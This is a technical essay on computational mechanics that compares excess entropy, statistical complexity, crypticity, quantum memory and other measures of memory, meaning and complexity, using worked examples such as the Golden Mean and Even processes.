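*Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) adds that the minimal predictor is unique. This is the kind of result needed for the theorem test, since the definition only groups pasts that give the same predictions and includes no condition about economy. (Many researchers also use C to measure complexity, which is a separate claim.) But the argument assumes that R is a summary of the past, so it does not cover a memory that contains anything else.

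### Crypticity

The two processes have the same h and C but different E. For the Golden Mean process, the future depends on the past only through the last symbol, so E is H(1) − h. Since a third of the symbols are 0s, this is 0.918 − 0.667, or 0.252 bits. For the Even process, E is 0.918 bits.

The gap has an exact formula. The causal state is as useful as the whole past for predicting, so E is the mutual information between the causal state and the future:

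E = C − H(causal state | future)

The last term, the crypticity, is the uncertainty about the causal state that remains even for someone who has seen the entire future. Because it cannot be negative, E is never larger than C.

In the Even process, the future reveals the state. The number of 1s before the next 0 is odd if the process was halfway through a pair and even otherwise, so the crypticity is zero. In the Golden Mean process, the state is clear if the next symbol is a 0, since a 0 cannot follow a 0. But two thirds of the time the next symbol is a 1, which is equally likely to have come from either state. Both states lead to the same state after a 1, so later symbols cannot reveal which one produced it. One bit of uncertainty two thirds of the time gives a crypticity of 0.667 bits.

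A predictor of the Golden Mean process therefore has to store 0.918 bits at every step, although only 0.252 of them ever show up in the process's later output. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) proves that crypticity is above zero exactly when two causal states can emit the same symbol and move to the same next state, because that transition erases the difference between them. The Even process has no such merger, so its crypticity is zero.

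This is easy to get wrong. Crutchfield and Jurgens, for example, give the Golden Mean process an excess entropy equal to its statistical complexity, which contradicts the calculation above and Crutchfield's own earlier papers. Mahoney and colleagues corrected a more interesting mistake by Wiesner and colleagues, whose formula for E counted only the information lost in a single step. The formula is correct for the Golden Mean and Even processes, the only two that Wiesner and colleagues considered. For a variant of the Golden Mean process in which at least two 1s must follow every 0, the formula gives an E of 1 bit, but the true value is 0.5 bits.

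The memory needed for prediction also depends on the direction of time. Suppose a process tosses a fair coin and emits the result. After a 1 it emits another 1. After a 0 it tosses again, emits that result, and then emits a 1. Either way it then starts over. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) calculates that an optimal predictor of this process needs 1.52 bits of memory, but that someone who reads the record backwards and guesses what came earlier needs 1.85 bits. The entropy rate is 0.6 bits per symbol in both directions, and E is 1.25 bits in both, since mutual information is symmetric.

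They also prove that E equals the mutual information between the forward causal states and the backward ones. *The Past and the Future in the Present* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2010) gives the proof in detail. The proof works because the past bears on the future only through the forward state, and the future bears on the past only through the backward state. The theorem turns a mutual information between two infinite sequences into one between two variables, which often have only a few values each. It also shows that E depends on how the two sets of states overlap, not on how large either set is. A process can have a large C and an E close to zero, so measuring mutual information alone would suggest it had almost no memory.

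### The memory needed to generate

Imitating a process is sometimes easier than predicting it. Suppose a coin turns over with probability 0.4 at each step, and the process then emits the side facing up. A predictor has to know which side was up last, and the two sides are equally common, so C is 1 bit. E is only 0.029 bits, because the last result barely changes the probabilities for the next.

A machine can produce the same statistics with less than 1 bit of memory. Turning the coin over with probability 0.4 is equivalent to tossing it afresh with probability 0.8 and leaving it alone with probability 0.2. The machine randomly selects one of these two actions a step in advance. If a fresh toss comes next, the last result no longer matters, so the machine stores a blank. Otherwise it stores the last result. The memory is blank 80 per cent of the time and holds heads or tails 10 per cent of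 the time each, so its entropy is 0.922 bits.

This does not contradict the theorem about optimal predictors, which covers only summaries of the past. The machine's memory contains something about the future that the past does not, because the machine makes a random choice before that choice affects the output. Until then, no observer could work out the choice from the past.

The saving can be much larger. Crutchfield and Feldman discuss a process they call the simple nondeterministic source. They describe it with three hidden states, but two behave identically, so two states are enough. State A always emits a 0, and the process then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. State B either emits a 0 and stays in B or emits a 1 and returns to A, also with equal probability. The process spends half its time in each state, so a machine can generate it with 1 bit of memory.

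An optimal predictor of this process, however, needs infinitely many causal states. After a 1, the observer knows that the process is back in A. If n 0s follow, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is half of that. This second probability is 0 straight after a 1, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. It is different for every n, so each n is a separate causal state. C is still finite, at about 2.71 bits, because long runs of 0s are rare. Crutchfield and Feldman put E at about 0.147 bits and warn that such small values are a misleading guide to the process's complexity.

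C is an entropy, so it measures average storage. Storing the states of many independent copies of the process together would take about C bits per copy. The example also shows that C is not the amount of memory a single predictor must have, because a predictor of the simple nondeterministic source needs a counter with no upper limit.

The memory of the smallest generator of a process has an entropy between E and C, and where it falls in that range varies from process to process. It never needs more than C, because the epsilon-machine can itself generate the process. Every generator needs at least E, by the data-processing inequality, because the process's future depends on its past only through the generator's memory.

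For the Golden Mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row, the least memory a classical mechanism needs is at the top of its possible range. No memory state between two neighbouring symbols can allow both to be 0, or the mechanism would sometimes produce two 0s in a row. The memory must therefore distinguish cases where the previous symbol was 0 from cases where the next will be 0. Each happens a third of the time, and distinguishing them takes at least 0.918 bits. The information shared by past and future, E, can thus be far less than the memory any classical mechanism needs to produce the process. This is perhaps the clearest reason not to treat E as the whole of memory.

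### The memory a quantum model needs

C is the least memory an optimal predictor can use if its states are perfectly distinguishable. Two states of a quantum system can overlap, which means no measurement can reliably tell them apart. A mixture of overlapping states has lower entropy than a mixture of distinct ones, so a quantum model can use less memory than C when two causal states lead to partly similar futures, because it has to distinguish them only as far as their futures differ.

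A single quantum bit is enough memory for the coin in the box. It stores "heads was up" and "tails was up" as two quantum states with an overlap of 2√(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.98, on a scale from 0 (perfectly distinct) to 1 (identical). This reduces the memory's entropy from 1 bit to 0.081 bits. *Occam's Quantum Razor* (Gu et al., 2011) uses perturbed coins of this kind as an example and proves that a quantum model needs less memory than the epsilon-machine for every process that has no reversible classical model, which here means every process whose C exceeds its E. According to *Enhancing quantum models of stochastic processes with error mitigation* (2021), such a model can end up in a superposition of the process's possible futures if nobody measures its outputs.

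Quantum memory cannot be smaller than E, because a quantum system cannot pass on more bits about the past than its own entropy. The table below gives all quantities in bits, except h, which is in bits per symbol.

| Process | h | E | Quantum model | Smallest classical generator | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Mean | 0.667 | 0.252 | 0.550 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Even | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
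| Coin in a box (turns over 40% of the time) | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.081 | at most 0.922 | 1 |

The quantum figure for the Golden Mean process is still more than twice E, and Gu and colleagues left open what such a gap means. Better quantum models might close it, in which case the idea that a process hides information would be an artefact of inefficient classical models. Or quantum theory might rule out a model that stores no more than E, which would make certain statistics impossible to simulate reversibly.

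"How much does this process remember?" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "how much does this program leak?". The answer may be the information that past and future share, or the information needed to predict or generate the process with a given kind of hardware. As with leakage, theorems connect the measures. E is a lower bound on all of them, and C is an upper bound on what the best model of any kind needs. The measures coincide whenever the crypticity is zero, so "memory" looks more like one concept with an unstated parameter than a set of concepts linked only by family resemblance.

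### Processes whose excess entropy has no limit

The processes so far have a finite E. In others, such as the Thue–Morse sequence, E keeps growing as one compares longer stretches of past and future. The sequence starts as a single 1 and grows by repeatedly replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. Five rounds give 10010110011010010110100110010110. The sequence never settles into a cycle, yet its entropy rate h is zero. E is therefore the limit of H(L), which grows without bound, roughly as the logarithm of L. Seeing more of the sequence always helps, because it narrows down one's position.

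Learning has a similar effect. Suppose someone picks a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then tosses it forever. Early tosses are evidence about the bias, and the bias governs later tosses, so past and future share information. With L past tosses, the shared information grows like ½ log₂ L, or about one bit each time the record quadruples in length. In *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby interpret this kind of growth as a measure of how much there is to learn. If K unknown parameters govern the process, the shared information grows like (K/2) log₂ L. If no finite number of parameters is enough, as when the unknown is an arbitrary smooth curve, it can grow faster, as a power of L. Human language may be an example, since Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney cite evidence that its excess entropy grows roughly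 as the square root of L.

This reading poses a problem for E as a definition of memory. The coin with the unknown bias has no memory, and once an observer knows the bias, the tosses are independent and E drops to zero. E is infinite only for someone who has yet to learn the bias, much as the entropy of the digits of π depends on whether the engineer counts the rule as known. For a process that does keep a record, such as a ledger that somebody updates, E would measure a property of the system. E can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because it is calculated only from the probabilities of sequences, without regard to what produces them.

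### Finding causal states in data

Everything above assumes we know the exact probabilities. With real data we have to estimate them, most directly by counting. Crutchfield and Jurgens give the standard estimate. The probability of a continuation after a certain stretch of past is estimated as the number of times the two occur together, divided by the number of times the stretch occurs. They also report a theorem that, for any stationary process and almost every past, predictions from longer and longer stretches converge on the prediction from the infinite past. But the number of possible stretches doubles with every extra binary symbol, so there is soon too little data to estimate the probabilities well.

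An analyst who looks only at short blocks of symbols can miss all of a process's structure. For example, suppose a process emits two fair random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. Crutchfield and Feldman point out that its entropy rate h is 2/3 of a bit per symbol, the same as for the Golden Mean and Even processes. Yet its blocks of one or two symbols have exactly the statistics of a fair coin, so the analyst would report an h of 1 and an excess entropy E of 0. More generally, they argue that regularities an observer misses appear as randomness. For the Golden Mean process, counting only single symbols gives 0.918 bits of randomness per symbol instead of 0.667.

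No fixed length is enough for the Even process. If the last ten symbols are all 1s, which happens one time in 32, an observer who has seen only those ten cannot tell whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. Crutchfield and Feldman's figure for its E is 0.902 bits, slightly below the exact 0.918, apparently because they worked with blocks of limited length. Mahoney and colleagues describe a worse case, which they call the Nemo process. It has only three causal states, but no finite stretch of observations is sure to contain all the information about which state the process is in. They knew of no finite method for calculating how long a stretch a given process requires.

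Reconstruction algorithms differ in how they group pasts. Crutchfield and Karl Young's original 1989 method compares the possible futures that follow each stretch of past and merges stretches whose futures match within a tolerance. CSSR, a later algorithm by Cosma Shalizi and Kristina Klinkner, starts with a single state, as if the data were coin flips, and splits off a new state when a statistical test finds that a longer stretch predicts differently. Both methods require the user to choose the longest stretch to consider, along with the tolerance for the first or the strictness of the test for the second.

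Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) study what an agent can do once it has the right model. They show that the agent's moment-by-moment measures of surprise and memory have stable statistics when the environment does. But they assume the agent already has the epsilon-machine, and set aside inference and overfitting as separate problems. Training a network to predict may be another way to find causal states, and researchers have found them represented inside transformers.

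More data will not remove every difficulty with C. Suppose the coin in the box turns over with probability 0.49 instead of 0.4. The two sides still give slightly different predictions, so C is 1 bit. At exactly 0.5 they give the same prediction, and C is 0. In a hundred shakes, the expected number of turns at 0.49 is only one fewer than at 0.5, while chance variation is about five either way, so an algorithm will usually find a single state. In a million shakes, the difference is 10,000 turns and the chance variation about 500, so the same algorithm will find two states, and the estimate of C will jump from 0 to 1 bit although the coin has not changed.

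Wentworth's argument that small errors do little harm fails here, because it requires a measure that stays close to the true value, and a tiny error in the probabilities can change C by a whole bit. E and the quantum memory do not have this problem for the coin, since both fall smoothly to zero as the probability approaches one half. At a probability of 0.49 they are about 0.0003 and 0.0015 bits. Real measurements almost never give two pasts exactly equal predictions, so an estimate of C depends partly on how small a difference the analyst chose to ignore.

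## Meaning of a single observation

Entropy rate, excess entropy and statistical complexity each describe a process as a whole, but an observer sees it one symbol at a time. A 1 in the record may be a chance event with no consequences, while another 1 in the same record completes a pattern. *Anatomy of a Bit* (James, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2011) shows how to divide the entropy of one symbol according to what it shares with earlier and later symbols. Crutchfield and Jurgens go further and define what a symbol means to an observer who has a model of the process.

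### Dividing the entropy of one symbol

Call X₀ the present. The future now starts at X₁, so the present belongs to neither past nor future. The past splits the entropy of the present into h bits that nobody could have predicted and a remainder, I(X₀; past), that somebody could. The future then splits each of these again, which gives three quantities:

- ephemeral information, r = H(X₀ | past, future), is new and has no bearing on anything later
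- bound information, b = I(X₀; future | past), is new and does bear on what comes later
- enigmatic information, q = I(X₀; past) − I(X₀; past | future), is what past, present and future all share

The unpredictable part is h = r + b, and the predictable part is b + q. The same b appears in both because the statistics of the process do not change with time. The amount of new information that matters later must therefore equal the amount of old information that shows up now and never again. A fourth quantity, elusive information, is I(past; future | X₀). It passes from past to future without being visible in the present symbol, so it is no part of that symbol's entropy. In total:

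H(X₀) = r + 2b + q

E = b + q + elusive information

The Golden Mean process, which never emits two 0s in a row, shows how h splits into r and b. All its new information comes after a 1, when the next symbol is a fair coin toss. Suppose someone misses this symbol and tries to infer it from the symbols that follow. A quarter of the time the following symbol is a 0, so the missing one must have been a 1. Otherwise the following symbol is a 1, and the odds are two to one that the missing symbol was a 0, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Later symbols do not help. On average, 0.689 of the 1 bit is lost and 0.311 is recoverable. Multiplying by two thirds, the share of symbols that follow a 1, gives an r of 0.459 and a b of 0.208, which add up to the h of 0.667.

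The table gives the division for five processes, in bits.

| Process | H(X₀) | r | b | q | Elusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 alternating | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 00011 repeating | 0.971 | 0 | 0 | 0.971 | 1.351 |
| Golden Mean | 0.918 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Even | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 | −0.415 | 0.667 |

The values for the coin and the alternating sequence are as expected. The third row corrects a small error by Crutchfield and Jurgens, who give q as log₂ n for any pattern that repeats every n steps. A binary symbol can carry at most 1 bit, so for a pattern such as 00011, some of the log₂ 5 bits that locate the process in its cycle must be elusive.

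In the last two rows, the Golden Mean and Even processes have the same h and the same C, but the Golden Mean process loses more than two thirds of its new information at once. The Even process loses none, because the past and future together always determine the present symbol. If the symbol is a 1, the number of 1s between it and the nearest 0 is odd on exactly one side. If it is a 0, the number is even on both sides. The symbol is therefore the exclusive-or of the two parities, which also explains the negative q. The past alone gives 0.252 bits about the present, but it gives 0.667 bits once the future is known. James and colleagues take a negative q as a sign that anyone who looks at past and future separately will miss something, though they say the literature has no consistent interpretation of negative values in general.

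The elusive information in the Even process comes from its 1s. A 1 is equally likely to be the first or the second of a pair. The past determines which it is and the future depends on it, but the symbol is the same in both cases. Each 1 therefore leaves out 1 bit, and two thirds of the symbols are 1s. James and colleagues argue that this is why people need models. The physical system that generates the process must store that bit, and since the present symbol doesn't contain it, a complete description needs hidden states as well as symbols. The Golden Mean process can be described without hidden states, because its last symbol contains everything from the past that helps predict the future.

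These quantities can also be negative for individual symbols where their averages cannot. In the Golden Mean process, only three pairs of neighbouring symbols can occur, 11, 10 and 01, and they are equally common. The probability of a 1 is 2/3 overall but 1/2 after another 1. The preceding 1 makes a second 1 less likely, so the second 1's predictable information is negative, at −0.415 bits. The second symbol in each of the other two pairs has 0.585 bits, and the average over all three pairs is 0.252 bits.

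This division is exact, but its labels need more caution because they describe relations between symbols and may misdescribe the mechanism. Suppose a device tosses a fair coin and writes every result on an internal tape that it never reads. Its r is 1 bit per toss, even though the device forgets nothing. The number of labels also grows quickly. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) extends the analysis from the symbol alone to one step of a model that both predicts the future and reconstructs the past. It arrives at fourteen quantities and gives algorithms to compute each exactly. One of them may well be the quantity that some concept needs, but being on the list is not evidence that a quantity deserves its name.

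### Surprise and meaning

Crutchfield and Jurgens distinguish two things that an observer gets from a symbol. One is surprise, which depends on the probability the observer assigned to the symbol. Shannon did not specify where that probability comes from, so two observers with different models will be surprised by different amounts. Crutchfield and Jurgens remove this freedom to choose a model by giving the observer the epsilon-machine, a model that the process itself determines.

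The other is meaning, in a sense that Crutchfield first proposed in 1992. The meaning of a symbol is the causal state to which it takes the observer, and its degree of meaning is

Θ = log₂ [1 / P(causal state)]

where P is the share of the time that the process spends in that state. For an observer who already knows the current state of the Even process, the values are as follows.

| 1s since the last 0 | Symbol | Surprise (bits) | State it leads to | Degree of meaning (bits) |
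|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 1 | between pairs | 0.585 |
| even | 1 | 1 | halfway through a pair | 1.585 |
| odd | 1 | 0 | between pairs | 0.585 |
| odd | 0 | infinite | none, since the model forbids it | 0 |

Surprise and meaning are different here. The two symbols that can follow an even count are equally surprising but have different meanings, because they lead to different states. A 1 has one meaning when it opens a pair and another when it closes one. A 0 has the same meaning as a 1 that closes a pair, because both leave the observer with the same expectations.

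### Testing the definition

Crutchfield and Jurgens prove that the average degree of meaning equals the statistical complexity C. The process spends a fraction P of its time in each causal state, so the average of log₂(1/P) is the entropy of the causal states, which is C. This result is much weaker evidence than the theorem that no optimal predictor can store less than C bits, because it follows directly from defining the degree of meaning as log₂(1/P), and that definition needs separate support.

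The theorem implies that average meaning must behave as C does. For the coin in a box, each result carries 1 bit of meaning when the probability of turning over is 0.49, but none when it is 0.5.

The alternating sequence is a harder case for the definition. Each of its two states has probability 1/2, so every symbol has 1 bit of meaning, even though an observer who knows the phase can predict every symbol and learns nothing from it. Every tick of the clock with a million-step cycle would have about 20 bits. The degree of meaning measures how much information it takes to specify the process's current state, and the latest symbol may have contributed none of that information. A better candidate for measuring the symbol's own contribution would be log₂ [1 / P(new state | old state)]. It is zero throughout the alternating sequence, and its average can never exceed h, because the old state and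 the symbol together fix the new state.

A forbidden symbol gives the opposite result. Its surprise is infinite, but its degree of meaning is zero, because it returns the observer's model to the start state, which represents having seen nothing and has a probability of 1. Crutchfield and Jurgens accept this, and remark that a meaningless measurement is therefore very informative. That is consistent as long as the model is fixed. But most people would call a forbidden symbol the most significant one in the record, since it proves the model wrong. Their observer cannot draw that conclusion because its model never changes.

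They also consider observers who start with the wrong model. Suppose that one of them watches the alternating sequence with the Golden Mean model. The sequence never contains two 0s in a row, so no forbidden symbol ever arrives to warn the observer. After each 1 the model treats 0 and 1 as equally likely, when in fact a 0 is certain, so the surprise at each 0 is 1 bit too high. The observer also gives 1.585 bits of meaning to every 0 and 0.585 to every 1, when the correct figure for both is 1 bit. (Crutchfield and Jurgens's table has errors of 1 and 0.585 bits for an observer who knows the state, but their formula gives 0.585 and −0.415.)

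On average this observer finds 1.085 bits of meaning per symbol, which is more than an observer with the right model would find. The excess has no upper limit. If the model assigns a probability of only one in a thousand to a 0 following a 1, each 0 seems to lead to a very rare state and gets 9.97 bits. The average then rises to 4.98 bits per symbol, though the sequence still only alternates. The definition therefore fails the optimisation test, since an observer could increase its score by adopting a worse model. Average surprise also rises, from 0 bits under the right model to 4.98, and describes the model's failure better than meaning does.

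The Golden Mean model does worse on the Even process, which allows runs of 0s. After the first 0 of a run, the observer concludes that a 1 must follow. The second 0 is then impossible under the model, so the model resets, and after the third 0 the observer again concludes that a 1 must follow. One symbol in nine is impossible under the model, and the observer learns nothing from these symbols.

The causal state is a more defensible part of the account than the number attached to it. For an observer with the right model, the state contains everything that past symbols imply about future ones. It is also the same for every such observer, because the minimal optimal predictor is unique. This is a narrow but real sense of "meaning". It explains how one symbol can mean different things in different contexts, and how two symbols can mean the same thing.

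The degree of meaning does not cover what a symbol refers to or why anyone should care. A fire alarm and a doorbell that lead to equally rare states get the same degree of meaning. Crutchfield and Jurgens call their observer a cognitive agent, but they specify that for now it only observes. Nothing it sees can help or harm it, so no state can matter more to it than another. Accounts of the information a system needs to survive start from the possibility of such help or harm.

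### Finding the state

The first symbol of the alternating sequence is different from the rest. Before it arrives the observer does not know the phase, and the symbol supplies exactly 1 bit. Crutchfield and colleagues measure this early stage by the synchronisation information, which adds up the observer's uncertainty about the causal state at every step from the start:

S = Σ H(causal state after L symbols | those L symbols)

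The sum runs over L = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is 1 bit for the alternating sequence and 0.918 bits for the Golden Mean process, because one symbol determines the state in both cases. For the Even process it is 3.17 bits, because an observer has to wait for a 0, which takes 10/3 symbols on average. If the first symbol is a 1, uncertainty about the state rises from 0.918 bits to 1 bit.

The name of S is a little misleading, because S is closer to a running total of uncertainty than to the amount of information an observer must learn. At the start, an observer lacks 0.918 bits for both the Golden Mean and Even processes. S is larger for the Even process because the uncertainty lasts longer and S counts it again at every step.

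Crutchfield and colleagues point out that a synchronising sequence, from which an observer could work out a device's state, will also drive the device into a known state if a designer can feed the symbols in as inputs. A computer has to reach such a state each time it starts.

### What a model adds

An observer can always find the states of an epsilon-machine that has finitely many of them, at least in the limit of a long record. Other models of the same process may have states that no record would reveal. Crutchfield and colleagues define gauge information as the uncertainty about a model's state that remains for somebody who knows the entire past and the entire future:

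gauge information = H(model state | past, future)

The term "gauge information" borrows from physics, where a gauge is a choice of description that makes no difference to anything observable. The epsilon-machine has no gauge information. The Golden Mean model gains some if we split its state "last symbol was 1" into two identical copies and choose between them at random each time. The entropy of the states then rises from 0.918 to 1.585 bits, and the extra 0.667 bits are all gauge information.

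In this example the gauge information is padding, and the obvious remedy is to delete it. That isn't always possible. Recall the coin in a box that turns over 40 per cent of the time, and the machine that imitates it by deciding one step ahead whether to toss the coin afresh or leave it alone. Crutchfield and colleagues prove that the entropy of any model's states is the sum of four parts. These are the excess entropy E, the crypticity (which for a general model is information from the past that never reaches the future), the gauge information, and what they call oracular information, which concerns the future but could not have come from the past. For the coin, in bits:

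| Model | E | Crypticity | Oracular | Gauge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-machine | 0.029 | 0.971 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Machine that decides ahead | 0.029 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.551 | 0.922 |

The second machine stores less than the epsilon-machine, but more than half of what it stores is gauge information, which is information that the observations do not determine. When the coin shows the same side twice in a row, an observer cannot tell from the record whether the machine tossed it again or left it alone. A machine may still need gauge information to work with a smaller memory. An observer who watched this machine forever would remain uncertain about its memory by 0.722 bits at every step, so its synchronisation information is infinite.

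## Complexity: measures that separate structure from randomness

Researchers also use the statistical complexity C to measure how complex a process is. They usually start from two things that should score low, a crystal and a gas. In a perfect crystal, one small group of atoms and a rule for repeating it determine the position of every other atom. In a gas, the molecules move almost independently, so the gas has hardly any structure to describe beyond its temperature and density. A living cell has far more structure than either.

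In *Measures of Statistical Complexity*, Feldman and Crutchfield treat it as generally agreed that perfectly ordered and maximally random systems have no structure. They add that between those extremes, equally random processes can differ enormously in structure. As a small example, the Golden Mean and Even processes have the same entropy rate h but very different excess entropies E.

### Why measures of randomness fail

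The entropy rate meets half of the requirement. It is 0 for a repeating pattern, but it is highest for coin tosses, the sequence most like a gas.

Kolmogorov complexity fails in the same way. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x and then stops. Unlike entropy, it applies to a single string and needs no probabilities. A million alternating digits have a very small K, because a program only has to print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a million. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but at most 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ self-contained programs of n − 10 bits or fewer, so at most about one string in a thousand can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

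*Measures of Complexity* (James 2018) gives the standard result that, for long sequences from a stationary process, the average K per symbol tends to h. Most of K in a noisy sequence therefore comes from the noise. K and h differ for the digits of π, which a short program can compute but whose frequencies look like those of random draws.

### The main candidates

The other measures are all meant to exclude noise, and each quantifies something different. E is the information a process's past and future share, and C is the memory an optimal predictor needs.

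Charles Bennett's *logical depth* (1988) is the time a near-shortest program takes to produce an object. A sequence of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program contains the sequence and prints it. A crystal is also shallow. A table of perfect chess moves would be very deep. A short program could generate it from the rules by searching every possible game, but the search would take an astronomical time. The definition allows near-shortest programs because an object should not count as deep if a program a few bits longer than the shortest could produce it quickly.

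*Sophistication*, which Koppel introduced in 1988, is the length of the regular part of an object's description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version. One looks for the simplest set S of strings in which x is a typical member:

sophistication of x = min K(S), over sets S with K(x|S) > log₂ |S| − c

Here |S| is the number of strings in S, K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program for x when S is given, and c is a small allowance. The condition means that, given S, no description of x is much shorter than its position in a list of S's members. For a sequence of coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of that length, which has a very short description. *Effective complexity*, from Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd (1996), has the same aim. It is the length of a description of an object's regularities, without the random details.

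López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet took a more direct route to the crystal-and-gas requirement. They multiplied the entropy of a variable with N possible values by its "disequilibrium", the distance of its probabilities from uniform:

H × Σ (p − 1/N)²

The entropy is zero for perfect order and the disequilibrium is zero for perfect randomness, so the product is zero in both cases.

One case in the comparison below comes from the logistic map, a simple population model in which a population x this year (as a fraction of some maximum) leads to r·x(1 − x) next year. As r increases, the population first settles at one value, then alternates between two, then cycles through 4, 8, 16 and so on. The period becomes infinite at r ≈ 3.57, and chaos begins just beyond that. If we write 1 whenever x is above one half and 0 otherwise, the sequence at r ≈ 3.57 has the same patterns as the one produced by starting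 with a single 1 and repeatedly replacing each 1 with 10 and each 0 with 11. Taking the exclusive-or of neighbouring symbols in the Thue–Morse sequence also produces this replacement sequence.

| Measure | Fair coin | 0, 1 alternating | Binary digits of π | Onset of chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate h (bits per symbol) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov complexity of n symbols | about n | grows like log₂ n | grows like log₂ n | grows like log₂ n |
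| Excess entropy E (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Statistical complexity C (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Logical depth | low | low | somewhat higher | low |
| Sophistication and effective complexity | low | low | low | low |
| Entropy × disequilibrium, for long blocks | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The statistical entries for π are calculated by treating its digits as data, on the assumption that they will keep looking like coin tosses. They have in every count so far, but nobody has proved that this will continue. The log₂ n terms are mostly the bits needed to specify when the program should stop.

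Only logical depth separates π from both the coin and the alternating sequence. The statistical measures cannot distinguish its digits from noise, and the measures based on program length are low because a short program generates the digits, so neither kind detects any structure. The logical depth of π is higher because that program has to do nontrivial arithmetic to produce each digit.

The measures differ much more at the onset of chaos. Sophistication is low because it measures the length of the replacement rule, which is short, and depth is low because the rule is quick to run. But C, the memory needed to keep one's place in the pattern, is infinite, and so is E, because an observer can keep narrowing down their position by reading ever longer records, as with the Thue–Morse sequence.

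The gap also appears in finite cases. One example is a sequence that repeats the results of 1,000 coin tosses forever. Its C is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, as for any cycle of that length. Its K is about 1,000 bits, because a program that generates the sequence has to contain the tosses. Its sophistication is close to zero, because it is a typical member of the set of sequences that repeat 1,000 binary digits.

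This makes it hard to accept James's description of C as the average sophistication of a process's output. He reasons that the average description of L symbols splits into C bits of model and hL bits of data. A description that first specifies the causal state does have that length, but it is not the shortest, since the entropy of L symbols approaches E + hL. For 100 symbols of the Golden Mean process, specifying the state first takes 67.6 bits on average, while the entropy is 66.9 bits. This difference, the crypticity, is in any case too small to matter for K, which changes by more than that when one switches programming languages.

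### Low values at both ends

Feldman and Crutchfield mainly criticize the product of entropy and disequilibrium. They apply it to tosses of a biased coin, which are independent, so any number of them should have no structure. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, their formula gives 0.15 for one toss, 0.60 for three, 0.81 for six and 0.18 for twenty. They remark that if the value is not zero, six coins should at least be twice as complex as three. They also prove that the product approaches zero as blocks get longer for a large class of processes with finite memory, including the Golden Mean process and simple models of magnets. The alternating sequence is outside that class, and its value stays at 0.5 as long as one doesn't know which symbol comes first.

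They then try to repair the measure by replacing the disequilibrium with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. For long binary sequences, the new product divided by the square of the length tends to h(1 − h). This is zero at h = 0 and h = 1, as required, but it depends only on how random the process is. The Golden Mean process, the Even process, and the process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or all get 0.222, although C is 0.918 bits for the first two and 2.25 bits for the third.

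The original product also does badly on the optimisation test. Feldman and Crutchfield cite work by Anteneodo and Plastino showing that, when there are very many outcomes, the product is highest if one outcome has a probability of 2/3 and the others are equally likely. By this measure, a lottery with very many tickets would have close to the maximum complexity if one ticket won two draws out of three and the rest had equal chances.

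They conclude more generally that vanishing at both extremes cannot single out a measure of complexity, because many quantities in physics and information theory already did so, including magnetic susceptibility, correlation length and mutual information. They ask for a clear statement of what a measure quantifies and what it is for.

Defenders of the product cite its applications. *Features of the Extension of a Statistical Measure of Complexity* reports that it detects a transition to chaos in the logistic map, and *Statistical Complexity and Fisher-Shannon Information. Applications* (2012) adds applications to synchronisation in cellular automata and to gases out of equilibrium. *Statistical measures of complexity for strongly interacting systems* addresses the objection about size by calculating the product for one spin at a time in a 40-by-40 model of a magnet. *Defining Complexity*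 agrees with Feldman and Crutchfield's analysis but suggests that some other amendment might work. These responses don't fully answer the objection, because a quantity can signal a transition without measuring structure, as magnetic susceptibility does, and a calculation for one spin cannot detect how spins are arranged. For example, when the product is calculated one symbol at a time, it is 0 for both the alternating sequence and the fair coin.

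It is unclear how the crystal-and-gas requirement applies to long cycles. Feldman and Crutchfield point out that zero entropy rate means perfect predictability, which is not the same as perfect order. A pattern of period 1,729 takes more memory to produce than one of period 1, and they consider it an advantage of E that it differs between the two. James says this behaviour violates the requirement, because a long cycle has no randomness but has a large E and C. He prefers the bound information b, the part of each new symbol's information that helps predict later symbols. This is 0 for the coin and for every cycle, but above 0 for the Golden Mean and Even processes. But b can never exceed the entropy rate h, so it is also 0 at the onset of chaos, where many people would expect complexity to be high. The choice between E and b therefore depends on whether a long cycle should count as a crystal.

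### Constants, proofs and the choice of what counts as noise

K depends on the programming language, but switching between any two languages changes it by at most a constant number of bits, the same for every string. This constant matters little when K is in the millions, but it can make comparisons between short strings depend on the choice of language. A language could have a one-letter command that prints 1001011100, so there is no objective sense in which that string is more random than 0101010101, contrary to what Finzi and colleagues write. The constant is a bigger problem for sophistication, because the regular part of a description may be no longer than the constant.

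K is also uncomputable, and Gregory Chaitin proved the stronger result that every formal system of proof has a length L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a K above L, although nearly all strings do. If it could, a program shorter than L could search for such a proof and print the string, so the string's K would be below L after all. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Sophistication exceeds K by at most a constant, so the system also can't prove that any particular string has a sophistication much above L, even though such strings exist.

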